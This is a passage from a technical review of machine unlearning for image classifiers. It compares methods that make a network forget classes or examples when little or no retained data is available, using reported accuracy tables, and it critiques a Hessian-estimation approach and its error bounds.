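UNSIR took less than four seconds to make ResNet-18 forget one CIFAR-10 class, including the time to learn the noise. The resulting model needed 90 epochs, each on 500 random training pictures, to relearn the class, compared with 77 for the retrained reference and 54 for a model unlearned by gradient ascent. By this measure, little of the class remained, although general damage to a network can also slow relearning.

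### What the retained examples do in each step

Tarun and colleagues also varied the number of retained pictures and measured accuracy after each step. They did this for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one class forgotten, so the original and reference accuracies are those in the first row above. They give no such breakdown for the vision transformer.

| Retained pictures per class | After impair: retain | After impair: forget | After repair: retain | After repair: forget |
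|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (1%) | 13.95 | 43.43 | 34.81 | 0.89 |
| 500 (10%) | 51.05 | 0.29 | 64.45 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 (20%) | 66.22 | 0.69 | 67.05 | 0.00 |
| 3,000 (60%) | 72.25 | 0.09 | 74.03 | 0.00 |

With 50 pictures per class, the impair step harmed the retained classes more than the class it was meant to erase. This fits the linear example, in which the noise alone does not single out the forgotten class. The repair step then recovered 21 points of retain accuracy, but it was still less than half its original value.

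When retained data are plentiful, UNSIR benefits from them mostly because they prevent damage during the impair step, even though the repair step trains only on retained data. With 1,000 pictures per class, retain accuracy was 66.22% after the impair step, and the repair step added less than one percentage point.

Training on the retained data also causes some of the forgetting. In another run, Tarun and colleagues lowered the learning rate of the impair step to 0.001. After that step the model still classified 72.06% of the forgotten class correctly, and the repair step reduced this to 0.80%. Training only on the other nine classes teaches a network to stop predicting the tenth. Ordinary fine-tuning on retained pictures, without noise, lowered accuracy on the forgotten class from 81.01% to 24.55%.

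Three of the experiments appear to use the same settings, but their final retain accuracies are 67.05%, 70.91% and 71.06%, so small differences between these runs mean little. Removing the penalty on pixel size gave 67.03% with ResNet-18, which is therefore weak evidence that the penalty helps.

Every run used some retained images. Tarun and colleagues say the method needs about 10–20% of the retain set, and they leave unlearning without any training samples to future work. Some later methods attempt this by also using noise in place of the retained data.

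### UNSIR in later evaluations

The networks in the 2021 experiments were weak by later standards, and evaluations on stronger ones differ on how well UNSIR forgets. In *MUBox*, Li and colleagues applied UNSIR with its original settings to a ResNet-18 with 93.24% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The unlearned model kept perfect accuracy on the retain set but still classified 70.46% of the forgotten class correctly.

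In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) got much better results on the same data. Forget accuracy fell to 0.48%, and retain accuracy was 91.84%, compared with 94.74% for the retrained reference. They also tested UNSIR on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes. Retain accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the reference in all these tests, but forgetting was less complete when many classes were removed. With ten classes of CIFAR-100 removed, UNSIR's forget accuracy was 14.58%, while SCRUB and SalUn, which use the forget set, brought it below 1%. Low forget accuracy also overstates the erasure, since a simple classifier trained on the UNSIR model's internal features recognised the forgotten CIFAR-10 class 85.29% of the time, compared with 77.35% for the reference.

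The learning rates may explain the disagreement about CIFAR-10. In the original experiments, raising the learning rate of the impair step from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered ResNet-18's final accuracy on the retained data from 71.47% to 41.07%. Rates chosen for a weakly trained network may be too low to make a well-trained one forget a class.

### GFOES and the 5% buffer

In *Synthetic Forgetting without Access*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to use fewer retained examples. Their method, GFOES, works in what they call the *few-shot zero-glance* setting, with no forget set and a retain buffer of 5%, 10% or 20%. Like UNSIR, it trains the model on synthetic images that carry the forgotten class's label, but it chooses those images partly for how little they damage the other classes.

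GFOES trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures. At each step, the generator produces a batch, and GFOES computes two losses. L_f is the original model's loss on the batch under the forgotten label. To get L_r, GFOES trains a copy of the model for one trial epoch on the batch and the buffer, and then measures the copy's loss on the buffer. The generator learns to minimise

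λ / L_f + (1 − λ) L_r.

The first term rewards pictures that, like UNSIR's noise, look nothing like the forgotten class to the model. Using the reciprocal keeps this term from dominating, because it can't fall below zero however large L_f becomes. The second term penalises pictures if training on them would make the model worse at the retained classes. GFOES adjusts λ as it runs to give more weight to whichever term is larger.

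The model itself then trains for one epoch on the generated pictures and the buffer at a learning rate of 0.004, and for a second epoch on the buffer alone at 0.0004. GFOES therefore uses retained data three times, once more than UNSIR.

The table shows percentage accuracy on the retained classes after forgetting one class of CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 or ten classes of CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50. Before unlearning, these accuracies were 90.23% and 71.49%. Accuracy on the forgotten classes was zero in every case shown.

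| | CIFAR-10: 5% | CIFAR-10: 10% | CIFAR-10: 20% | CIFAR-100: 5% | CIFAR-100: 10% | CIFAR-100: 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFOES | 86.35 | 87.93 | 88.97 | 67.00 | 68.06 | 69.47 |
| UNSIR | 84.00 | 84.19 | 86.94 | 63.53 | 65.31 | 67.78 |
| New model trained on the buffer | 47.21 | 58.43 | 69.38 | 47.23 | 50.95 | 54.24 |

Song and colleagues label the last row "Retrain" and call it a gold standard, but the true retrained reference would train on the whole retain set. The row is still useful because it shows how little a new model learns from 250 pictures per class. GFOES reaches 86.35% with the same pictures, so most of the retained knowledge must come from the original model. The buffer mainly keeps the model from losing that knowledge.

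GFOES with a 5% buffer kept more accuracy than UNSIR with 10% for both forget-set sizes tested on each of three datasets. So in these experiments, GFOES needed at most half as much retained data as UNSIR to reach a given accuracy. With 5%, it was still about four points less accurate than the original model in both experiments in the table.

The generator contributed less than it might seem to the reduction from 20% in the original UNSIR experiments to 5% here. UNSIR itself kept 84.00% with a 5% buffer in these tests, compared with only 64.45% with a 10% buffer in 2021. Song and colleagues started from a better-trained network, which may account for much of the difference. The generator also takes a long time to train. On CIFAR-10, GFOES took 620 seconds, including 598 to train the generator, while UNSIR took 27. Song and colleagues argue that the extra time produces deeper forgetting, because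 they found that UNSIR changes mainly the network's final layer.

They also tested training the model on generated pictures alone in the first epoch and then on a 10% buffer. Retain accuracy fell from 87.54% to 60.81% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.72% to 40.94% on CIFAR-100. As with UNSIR, later repair could not make up for the lack of retained examples during the damage. Training on the buffer alone still lowered forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 86% to 11.30%. Every run used the buffer at some stage, and the generator that made the pictures had also trained with it.

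## Replacing retained data with generated or unrelated data

Soon after developing UNSIR, Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022) tried to do without the retained images as well. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* assumes that the operator has only the trained model and the labels of the classes to forget, so the method has to generate all the data it trains on. Later methods instead alter the forget images until the model classifies them as something else, or use photographs from other collections.

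### Error-minimising noise

The zero-shot version of UNSIR replaces the retained pictures with *error-minimising noise*. For each retained class i, it starts from random pixels N_i and adjusts them to minimise

ℓ(N_i, i),

the trained model's loss on N_i under the label i. The model then trains on this noise together with UNSIR's error-maximising noise for the class to forget. Chundawat and colleagues reason that real pictures of a class have a very low loss too, so pictures with a low loss should be able to stand in for them.

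The table gives percentage accuracies after forgetting one class, for this method ("noise") and for their other method, gated knowledge transfer (GKT). MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and LeNet is a small early network. Forget accuracy was zero for GKT and the retrained reference in every row.

| Network and data | Retain: original | Retain: retrained reference | Retain: noise | Retain: GKT | Forget: noise |
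|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllCNN, MNIST | 97.84 | 99.25 | 10.57 | 97.12 | 0.00 |
| AllCNN, SVHN | 94.52 | 93.02 | 72.92 | 92.43 | 42.32 |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 84.05 | 85.72 | 20.48 | 81.97 | 5.11 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 59.80 | 62.93 | 55.32 | 41.32 | 23.98 |
| ResNet-9, MNIST | 98.57 | 98.83 | 12.32 | 94.57 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-9, SVHN | 82.76 | 94.24 | 53.75 | 39.44 | 49.65 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 84.83 | 85.61 | 10.85 | 56.83 | 0.00 |

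In three of the seven rows, the noise method left the model no better than guessing. In most of the others, the model still recognised much of the class it was supposed to forget. Chundawat and colleagues attribute these results to the poor quality of the noise. They also dropped UNSIR's repair step, because repairing the model on noise did not raise its accuracy on real pictures.

A likely reason is that noise can have a low loss without resembling real images. A network will confidently classify countless pixel patterns as "dog", and few of them look like a dog. The model can keep classifying the generated patterns correctly while losing the ability to classify photographs. The noise also has almost no loss at the start, so training on it barely affects the weights until the damage has begun.

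### Gated knowledge transfer

GKT does not edit the trained model. It trains a new network of the same design from random weights, with the old model T as the teacher and the new one S as the student. A generator turns random numbers into pictures x, and learns to raise

KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) = Σ_k T_k(x) log(T_k(x) / S_k(x)),

where T_k and S_k are the two networks' probabilities for class k. The generator therefore moves towards pictures on which the student does not yet agree with the teacher. The student learns to lower the same divergence, plus a penalty for differences between the two networks' internal activity at several layers. It takes ten steps for each step of the generator.

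The "gate" is a filter that lets a picture through only if T_k(x) < ε for every class k that the student should not learn. The threshold ε has to be below 0.1 for ten classes, because even an untrained network gives each class about that much probability on average. With ε at 0.5, training never came near its target, and at 0.1 it stopped about halfway because no more pictures passed. Chundawat and colleagues chose 0.01.

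On AllCNN and CIFAR-10, GKT kept 81.97% accuracy on the retained classes, less than four points below the reference. The same team's Bad Teacher method, which trains on retained data, kept 83.71% but still classified 5.56% of the forgotten class correctly. On ResNet-9, however, GKT fell nearly 29 points short of the reference on CIFAR-10 and 55 points short on SVHN. Chundawat and colleagues acknowledge that GKT is less effective in very large models. It also works only for whole classes, since its filter relies only on class labels.

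These results depended on real data for choosing a checkpoint. Once the student agrees with the teacher on the retained classes, the forgotten class is the main disagreement left. The generator then produces more pictures like that class, and enough of them get past the filter for the student to start learning it. With AllCNN on MNIST this happened around epoch 250. Chundawat and colleagues tested on real pictures and reported the checkpoint with the highest retain accuracy among those with zero forget accuracy. An operator without real pictures could test on synthetic ones instead. In two experiments with AllCNN, accuracy on pictures reconstructed from the model rose and fell at nearly the same epochs as accuracy on real ones.

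The drop in retain accuracy also varied with the class removed. When Chundawat and colleagues removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn from AllCNN, retain accuracy was on average 5.22 points below the reference. The gap was 0.09 points for deer, but 10.53 for cats and 10.63 for dogs. Cats and dogs are the two classes that image classifiers most easily confuse. A classifier will often give a generated picture of a dog more than a 1% probability of being a cat, so a filter against cats would block many of the pictures that the student needs to learn dogs.

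### A less wasteful filter

*Toward Efficient Data-Free Unlearning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces GKT's performance losses to over-filtering. The generator's objective most rewards images of classes where the teacher's probability is high and the student's is low. Since the student never learns the forgotten class, its probability for that class, S_f, stays near zero, and the generator can always increase the divergence by raising the teacher's probability, T_f. It therefore produces more and more images of the forgotten class, which the filter discards along with many images of retained classes that resemble the forgotten one.

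A looser filter still lets the student learn the forgotten class. Zhang and colleagues tried blocking only the pictures that the teacher classified as that class. The AllCNN student trained this way still recognised 65.67% of real pictures of the class on CIFAR-10 and 90.33% on SVHN. It learned the class from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to that class on pictures of other things.

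Their method, ISPF, changes both the generator's loss and the filter. The loss now rewards disagreement on the retained classes and penalises it on the forgotten ones. Since S_f is always near zero, the generator can reduce that penalty most easily by producing pictures with a low T_f. The filter now keeps every picture and changes the teacher's outputs instead. It lowers the teacher's raw score t_k (before conversion to probabilities) for each forgotten class to min(t), the lowest score of any class, and divides the total amount removed equally among the retained classes.

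Suppose cat is the class to forget, and the teacher gives a picture scores of 5 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for truck, which correspond to probabilities of 72.7%, 26.8% and 0.5%. GKT would discard this picture. ISPF sets the cat's score to 0 and adds 2.5 to each of the others, so the student learns from probabilities of 0.1% for cat, 98.1% for dog and 1.8% for truck. Adding the same number to every retained score leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, with dog still about 55 times as probable as truck, so the student still learns how the teacher ranks the retained classes.

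The table shows percentage accuracy on the retained classes, averaged over runs that each forgot one of the ten classes. "Distillation only" is a student trained on generated images and not required to forget anything. Accuracy on the forgotten class was zero for the reference, GKT and all versions of ISPF.

| | AllCNN, SVHN | AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, SVHN | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
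| Original model | 93.86 | 90.91 | 94.34 | 92.02 |
| Retrained reference | 94.14 | 91.39 | 94.43 | 92.40 |
| Distillation only | 91.37 | 84.85 | 91.72 | 83.25 |
| GKT | 55.23 | 57.62 | 88.75 | 58.11 |
| ISPF, new generator loss only | 90.88 | 84.93 | 90.75 | 80.54 |
| ISPF, new filter only | 91.15 | 76.76 | 91.61 | 81.21 |
| ISPF, both | 92.68 | 86.02 | 91.92 | 83.33 |

ISPF is as accurate as distillation alone, so forgetting now causes almost no loss of accuracy. The remaining loss, five to nine points on CIFAR-10, comes from teaching a new network with generated images. On CIFAR-100, distillation alone reached 61.81% and ISPF reached 62.14% after forgetting one class, compared with 70.36% for the reference. The generator apparently covers each class less well when there are more classes.

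The advantage over GKT may be smaller than it appears in the table. In the original experiments with AllCNN on CIFAR-10, GKT averaged about 80% over the ten classes, compared with 57.62% here. Zhang and colleagues built GKT on a different distillation procedure and may not have used real images to choose the best checkpoint.

The CIFAR-100 results support the explanation that GKT's filter also blocks classes similar to the forgotten ones. When GKT forgot ten classes from ten different groups of similar classes, it kept 49.86% accuracy on the remaining classes. When the ten classes came from only two groups, it kept 56.04%. ISPF kept 62.58% in the ten-group case.

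### Altered copies of the forget set

A method can make its proxies from the forget set if that is still available. An adversarial example is a picture with a small change, often invisible to people, that causes a network to misclassify it. *Learning to Unlearn* (Cha, Cho et al., 2023) builds on earlier evidence that such changes contain features of the attack's target class. A picture of a cat altered until the model classifies it as a truck may therefore preserve some of what the model has learned about trucks.

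Their method is forget-only, and it removes individual examples instead of whole classes. Before unlearning, it makes several altered copies x′ of each forget picture x, each aimed at a random wrong label y′. It then minimises

−ℓ(x, y) + ℓ(x′, y′) + Σ_i (1 − Ω_i)(w_i − w_i⁰)².

The first term is gradient ascent on the forget set. The second preserves the model's original answers on the altered copies, which keeps the boundaries between classes near where they were. In the third, w_i⁰ is a weight's original value and Ω_i, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the model's output on the forget set responds to that weight. The penalty for changing a weight is largest when the weight has little effect on that output. Cha and colleagues found that the altered copies were effective without this penalty, and that the penalty helped most when the model had to forget repeatedly.

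Cha and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and report that it preserves accuracy on the remaining data well. However, Ahmed and colleagues report that both test and retain accuracy drop significantly as the number of forgotten examples grows. Cha and colleagues want the model to misclassify every forgotten picture, rather than pursue the usual goal of matching a retrained model, because they doubt that matching one prevents leaks. Their benchmark is an "oracle" that trains on the retain set while raising the loss on the forget set. Compared with a retrained model, the method forgets too much.

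*Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ZS-PAG, which uses altered copies of the forget-set pictures to decide which changes to the weights are safe. Chen and colleagues call the setting zero-shot, but their method, unlike GKT, receives the forget set. ZS-PAG alters each picture in that set just enough to move it into the class that the model ranks second. It then feeds about 100 altered pictures per retained class through the model, records the inputs x to each layer, and computes the subspace S that these inputs mainly occupy.

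Consider a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W. An ordinary training step changes W by −η∇ℓ. ZS-PAG instead uses

W → W − η (∇ℓ) P, with P = I − SSᵀ,

where the columns of S are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. If an input x lies in that subspace, Px = 0 and the layer's output Wx does not change. If this holds in every layer, the network gives the same answer as before. The protection fails to the extent that real retained pictures produce inputs outside the subspace.

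Chen and colleagues prove that the retain loss stays approximately unchanged, but only under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which rules out local minima that are not global. ZS-PAG also chooses the labels it uses to retrain on the forget pictures. It searches for labels that should lower the loss on retained data, using a Hessian-based estimate with the altered copies in place of the retain set. A penalty keeps these labels away from the true ones.

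The next table gives test accuracies in percent. The forget sets were two people from a collection of face photographs, one class of SVHN, one class of CIFAR-10 and ten classes of CIFAR-100. However, a later table in the paper lists the same CIFAR-100 figures as results for forgetting one class. The networks were a ResNet for the faces and CIFAR-100, a VGG (an older convolutional design) for SVHN, and a vision transformer for CIFAR-10.

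| | Faces: retain | Faces: forget | SVHN: retain | SVHN: forget | CIFAR-10: retain | CIFAR-10: forget | CIFAR-100: retain | CIFAR-100: forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.17 | 96.05 | 95.52 | 91.30 | 83.80 | 63.97 | 73.31 | 72.07 |
| Retrained reference | 96.31 | 0.00 | 95.56 | 0.00 | 86.57 | 0.00 | 75.36 | 0.00 |
| SalUn | 85.20 | 1.28 | 95.85 | 3.48 | 87.51 | 6.47 | 74.68 | 1.67 |
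| SalUn without retained data | 77.50 | 0.00 | 80.38 | 5.86 | 80.77 | 4.60 | 67.82 | 0.00 |
| GKT | 73.10 | 0.99 | 94.25 | 2.95 | 74.67 | 9.83 | 63.53 | 6.00 |
| ZS-PAG | 96.48 | 1.92 | 95.63 | 0.21 | 85.47 | 1.40 | 75.54 | 2.00 |

Without retained data, SalUn, an established method, lost about 15 points of retain accuracy on SVHN and about seven on each CIFAR collection. When Chen and colleagues removed three SVHN classes instead of one, its retain accuracy fell from 96.48% to 52.48%, while ZS-PAG kept 96.58%. Across the four collections in the table, ZS-PAG's retain accuracy was never more than about a point below the reference.

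Most of this effect comes from the subspace. On SVHN, retraining the model on the forget images with random labels lowered retain accuracy to 80.41%. Projecting the same updates using the estimated subspace raised it to 95.01%, while using a random subspace lowered it to 59.08%. The choice of labels added 1.8 to 3.3 points on CIFAR-10. The quality of the altered images hardly mattered, since retain accuracy stayed around 85% whether the attack changed the model's prediction for 52% or 99% of them.

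The evidence of forgetting is weaker. After the removal of three SVHN classes, a membership inference attack scored 47.81% on ZS-PAG, 43.19% on GKT and 39.38% on the reference. Scores closer to the reference are better, so GKT did better than ZS-PAG on this test. All the experiments removed whole classes, and ZS-PAG would need changes to forget scattered examples. If it had to forget some images of cats and keep others, the two sets would occupy much the same subspace, so an update that cannot affect the retained images could do little to the forgotten ones.

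### Photographs from other collections

Bonato, Cotogni and Sabetta, in *Is Retain Set All You Need in Machine Unlearning?* (2024), replace the retain set with ordinary photographs that the model never trained on. A classifier trained on CIFAR-100 has no class for many ImageNet photographs, but the probabilities it assigns to them still reflect what it has learned. Their method, SCAR, therefore keeps these probabilities close to the original model's during unlearning. If they stay the same on enough photographs, the edited model should also keep its knowledge of the retained classes.

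SCAR minimises λ₁L_M + λ₂L_D. The second term compares the edited model's outputs q with the original model's outputs p on the outside photographs:

L_D = ½ KL(q ‖ p) + ½ KL(p ‖ q).

For each forget picture, SCAR's forget term L_M takes the feature vector z that the network computes before its final layer and moves it towards the nearest class other than the true one. The distance to a class is √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of that class's features. A deviation adds less to this distance in directions where the class's features vary more. The developer has to compute and store μ and Σ while the training data are still available, so SCAR needs these stored summaries as well as surrogate data.

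Bonato and colleagues compared SCAR with SCRUB and DUCK, all using ResNet-18. DUCK, their earlier method, also moves forget images towards the nearest wrong class, but it trains on retained data. In the table, the class experiments remove one class, and the scattered experiments remove a random 10% of the training set. The figures are percentages averaged over ten runs, and the retain figures are measured on test images of the retained classes.

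| | Class, CIFAR-10: retain | Class, CIFAR-10: forget | Class, CIFAR-100: retain | Class, CIFAR-100: forget | Scattered, CIFAR-10: test | Scattered, CIFAR-10: forget | Scattered, CIFAR-100: test | Scattered, CIFAR-100: forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.64 | 88.34 | 77.55 | 77.50 | 88.54 | 99.49 | 77.23 | 99.63 |
| Retrained reference | 88.05 | 0.00 | 77.97 | 0.00 | 84.13 | 84.56 | 77.27 | 76.87 |
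| SCRUB | 87.88 | 0.00 | 77.29 | 2.00 | 78.02 | 82.53 | 73.33 | 92.46 |
| DUCK | 85.53 | 0.00 | 71.57 | 1.00 | 85.96 | 86.05 | 74.74 | 75.51 |
| Gradient ascent | 76.27 | 0.56 | 62.84 | 0.50 | 79.35 | 87.11 | 60.83 | 76.77 |
| SCAR | 87.71 | 0.97 | 72.93 | 2.00 | 86.14 | 88.40 | 73.23 | 75.63 |

SCAR uses no retained images, yet it performs about as well as DUCK. It is the first method described here to forget scattered examples to about the right degree with surrogate data alone. On CIFAR-100, its forget accuracy was within about one percentage point of the reference's, and a membership inference attack did no better than chance. However, its test accuracy was four points lower than the reference's.

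The outside photographs matter most when the forget set is scattered across classes. Without L_D, retain accuracy after removing one CIFAR-100 class was 66.90%, but test accuracy after removing scattered pictures was 18.83%. Pushing thousands of pictures from every class towards wrong classes severely damages the model unless something constrains it. However, training on the photographs also lowers accuracy. In the class experiment, training with L_D and no forget loss reduced retain accuracy from 77.55% to 72.09%, so the surrogate seems to account for most of SCAR's gap to the reference. Bonato and colleagues kept about 76% this way with other settings, so better tuning might reduce the gap.

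A variant of SCAR works without the forget set. It classifies the outside photographs with the original model and uses those assigned to the forgotten class in place of the forget set. On CIFAR-100 it reached 71.09% retain accuracy and 0.70% forget accuracy. The variant needed about 6,000 photographs to do as well as the standard version, and like GKT, it can forget only whole classes. Standard SCAR reached 81.99% retain accuracy with a vision transformer, down from 85.51% before unlearning.

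*RUAGO* (Lee et al., 2025) combines several of these ideas. Its generator is pretrained on outside data, so it can produce structured images from the start, whereas GKT's generator starts from random weights. RUAGO then uses the generated images, which become more complex as training proceeds, to transfer knowledge from the original model to the edited one. It also uses model inversion, which reconstructs typical inputs from a trained model, to bring the generated images closer to the original training data. For the forget set, RUAGO uses an adversarial attack to produce soft labels, which spread probability over several classes and are meant to avoid the excessive damage that training on a single wrong label can cause. Lee et al. report that RUAGO consistently outperforms earlier retain-free methods on several image datasets and architectures, and that it matches or exceeds methods that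 use retained data.

### What a substitute must share with the real data

Bonato and colleagues tested five surrogates for the retained data on CIFAR-100. Retain accuracy was 72.93% with photographs from ImageNet, 71.61% with everyday scenes from COCO, 72.20% with 2,000 miscellaneous photographs, and 72.13% with synthetic pictures distilled from ImageNet. With random noise, it fell to 16.62%. The surrogate therefore needs visual structure but can come from a different dataset than the retained data.

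These tests don't fully support their claim that the kind of content makes no difference. A statistical test confirmed that the surrogates' pixel values have different distributions from those of the training sets, but this is little evidence that the images show different subjects. ImageNet and COCO contain many animals, vehicles and household objects, as does CIFAR-100. Tiny-ImageNet, on which they also tested SCAR, is a selection from ImageNet. A harder test would use everyday photographs as surrogates for a model trained on X-rays or faces.

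*Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) includes a similar test on models that fill in missing parts of pictures. Replacing the real retain set with pictures of other classes from the same collection reduced performance only slightly. As in the earlier test, the substitutes were the same general kind of picture as the retain set, despite the different classes.

The ZS-PAG results suggest that surrogate pictures protect the other classes when they produce internal activity in the network similar to that of the retained pictures. ZS-PAG's altered pictures still look like the forgotten class to a person, but they produce this activity, which the projection depends on. This would also explain why error-minimising noise fails, since it matches the retained data only in the network's final output, and why photographs of unfamiliar objects work, since their edges, textures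 and shapes activate many of the same features. No experiment here measures this overlap and uses it to predict how much accuracy a given surrogate will preserve. An operator without retained pictures therefore has no tested way to choose a surrogate in advance, or to check afterwards how much accuracy the model has lost.

### Whether imitation data keep the privacy benefit

Deleting the retain set protects people's privacy less if generated pictures reproduce the deleted records. RUAGO deliberately makes its pictures close to the original training data. *CovarNav*, a method for forgetting a whole class, also uses model inversion to make proxies for the training set. Attackers use model inversion to approximate training data too. Chundawat and colleagues ran such an attack on a digit classifier and recovered circle-like patterns for the digit 0. After GKT removed that digit, the attack recovered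 only random patterns, as it did from the retrained reference model.

Pictures generated from a model alone cannot contain more information about its training data than the model does. An operator who keeps the model therefore creates no new leak in principle by generating pictures from it, although pictures are easier to inspect and copy than weights. But the pictures come from the old model, which still contains the forget set, so the operator must delete the generator and its pictures along with the old model after unlearning. This matters especially for GKT, whose generator produces more pictures of the forgotten class as training continues. Chundawat and colleagues attacked the unlearned model but not the generator.

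The unlearned model can also inherit information through the teacher's outputs. One student learned a class without seeing any picture that the teacher assigned to that class. ISPF blocks the most obvious route, but its ResNet-18 student relearned the forgotten CIFAR-10 class in 28% of the steps that the retrained reference needed. A student that had not been required to forget anything needed 4% as many steps as the reference. Fast relearning does not prove that the forgotten data left a trace, because it may partly reflect features that the student learned from other classes.

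GKT's own membership test is also inconclusive. The attack classified every picture as training data, including test pictures that neither network had seen. Chundawat and colleagues attribute this to the student's very confident predictions and argue that the attack cannot distinguish training pictures from other pictures, but a different attack might still succeed.

Public photographs avoid the problem of imitation because they contain no training records, but SCAR's stored class statistics are computed from those records. In a face-recognition system, a class mean describes one person's face and must be deleted if that person requests it. The statistics also take up space. Bonato and colleagues count 29 megabytes of surrogate photographs for CIFAR-100, compared with 145 for the retain set, but 100 full covariance matrices for ResNet-18's 512 features would add about 105 megabytes at 32-bit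 precision. The covariances may be unnecessary, since a version of SCAR that used only the angle between a picture's features and the class means had 72.74% accuracy on the retained classes, nearly the same as the full method.

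## Estimating the retained data's Hessian from the forget set

The Newton step, w + H_r^(-1) g_f, needs the retained data only for the Hessian H_r, so an operator who could estimate H_r would need neither the retained examples nor surrogate pictures in their place. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, used the step to remove examples from linear classifiers, and computed the Hessian from the retained data. Ahmed and colleagues try to estimate the Hessian from the trained model and the forget set alone, so their method is forget-only. They designed it for linear classifiers with convex losses, then applied it to networks whose last few layers they had replaced with a linear approximation.

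### Deriving the estimate

Let L_r be the loss on the retain set and v a change to the trained weights w. The change in the retain loss is ΔL_r(v) = L_r(w + v) − L_r(w), and a second-order Taylor expansion gives

ΔL_r(v) ≈ g_rᵀv + ½ vᵀH_r v.

At an exact optimum g_r = −g_f, so

½ vᵀH_r v − g_fᵀv − ΔL_r(v) ≈ 0.

The operator chooses v and can compute g_f from the forget set. If the operator also knew ΔL_r(v), each choice of v would give one linear equation in the entries of H_r, and enough equations would determine the matrix. But measuring ΔL_r(v) requires the retained data, so Ahmed and colleagues replace ΔL_r(v) with ΔL_f(v), the change in the loss on the forget set.

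Their method draws m random perturbations v_1, …, v_m and looks for the matrix X that minimises

(1/m) Σ_i (½ v_iᵀX v_i − g_fᵀv_i − ΔL_f(v_i))².

X must also be positive semi-definite, meaning vᵀXv ≥ 0 for every v, as the Hessian of a convex loss always is. Minimising such an objective over positive semi-definite matrices is a semi-definite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle. The operator then uses X in place of H_r in the Newton step and adds a little random noise to hide any remaining trace of the deleted data.

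### What the fit recovers

The whole method depends on replacing ΔL_r(v) with ΔL_f(v). Ahmed and colleagues justify this by assuming that the loss cannot change faster than some fixed rate. For a small enough v, both changes are then close to zero and therefore close to each other.

The trouble is that the curvature term ½ vᵀH_r v is also close to zero, and it shrinks faster. The two losses have opposite gradients at w, so a small change to the weights that lowers one raises the other by about the same amount. To second order, the error in the substitution is

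ΔL_r(v) − ΔL_f(v) ≈ −2g_fᵀv + ½ vᵀ(H_r − H_f)v,

where H_f is the Hessian on the forget set. Halving v halves the first part of this error, but it divides the curvature term by four. Smaller perturbations therefore make the error larger relative to the quantity that the method is trying to measure.

The paper's error bound does not use small perturbations anyway. It draws each component of v from a standard normal distribution, so with d weights the length of v is about √d, or about 23 for a classifier with 512 weights. Random directions do have one advantage, which is that v and −v are equally likely, so the gradient terms cancel on average. To see what is left, replace ΔL_f(v) with its own Taylor expansion, g_fᵀv + ½ vᵀH_f v. The expression that the method squares becomes

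½ vᵀ(X − H_f)v − 2g_fᵀv.

Its square, averaged over normal perturbations, is the mean square of the first term plus 4‖g_f‖², because the product of the two terms averages to zero. Only the first term depends on X, and its mean square is smallest when X = H_f. With enough perturbations, the method therefore returns the forget set's Hessian instead of the retain set's. Ahmed and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their objective and is exact for a squared loss.

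In the earlier example of deleting 9 from 2, 4 and 9, the deleted example has second derivative 1, so the estimate tends to X = 1, while the true H_r is 2. The step therefore goes twice as far as it should, from 5 to 5 − 4/1 = 1 instead of to 3.

The estimate is too small because the retain loss sums over more examples than the forget loss. When an operator forgets a random 5,000 of 50,000 images, the retain Hessian is about nine times the forget Hessian, so the step is about nine times too long. An operator who knows the training set's size can correct this by multiplying the estimate by the ratio of retained to forgotten examples. In the small example, the ratio is 2 and the corrected step ends at 3.

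With this correction, the forget Hessian is a reasonable estimate for a large random forget set, whose pictures have similar statistics to the rest. It is a poor estimate for a whole class, whose pictures share features that the others lack, and for a small request. Ten photographs of one person, for example, provide curvature in at most ten of the 512 directions of a classifier with 512 weights. Where the estimate is good, operators don't need the perturbations or the semi-definite program, because they can compute the forget Hessian directly. For a linear model with half the squared error as its loss, it is the sum of xxᵀ over the forget examples x.

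Improving the fit cannot remove the difficulty in every case. Radić and colleagues prove that even for ridge regression, a linear model with a squared loss and a penalty on large weights, the trained weights and the forget set do not always determine the retrained model.

### The two error bounds

Ahmed and colleagues bound the difference between their estimate and the true retain Hessian by

2e√d / (2 + d).

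Here d is the number of weights, and e is the largest difference between ΔL_r(v_i) and ΔL_f(v_i) over all the perturbations. The bound is on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If e stays fixed, the bound shrinks roughly as 1/√d. From this they infer that the method may work well for deep networks, which have very many weights.

But e usually grows with d. Suppose the retain Hessian exceeds the forget Hessian by the same amount c in every direction, so that H_r − H_f = cI. Since the squared length of v is about d, the curvature part of the error is about ½cd. With e set to this value, the bound is roughly c√d, the Frobenius norm of cI. In this case the bound guarantees only that the estimate is no further from the retain Hessian than the forget Hessian is, and adding weights does not help.

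The proof also has a gap. It bounds the method's objective above and below by two simpler functions, then places the objective's minimizer between theirs. This does not follow, because a function that lies between two others can reach its minimum at a point that is not between their minimizers.

The other bound concerns the unlearned model. If w′ is the result of the step, the paper's theorem limits the size of the retain gradient at w′, which would be zero at the retrained optimum:

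‖g_r(w′)‖ ≤ γ (n − n_f) ‖X^(-1) g_f‖².

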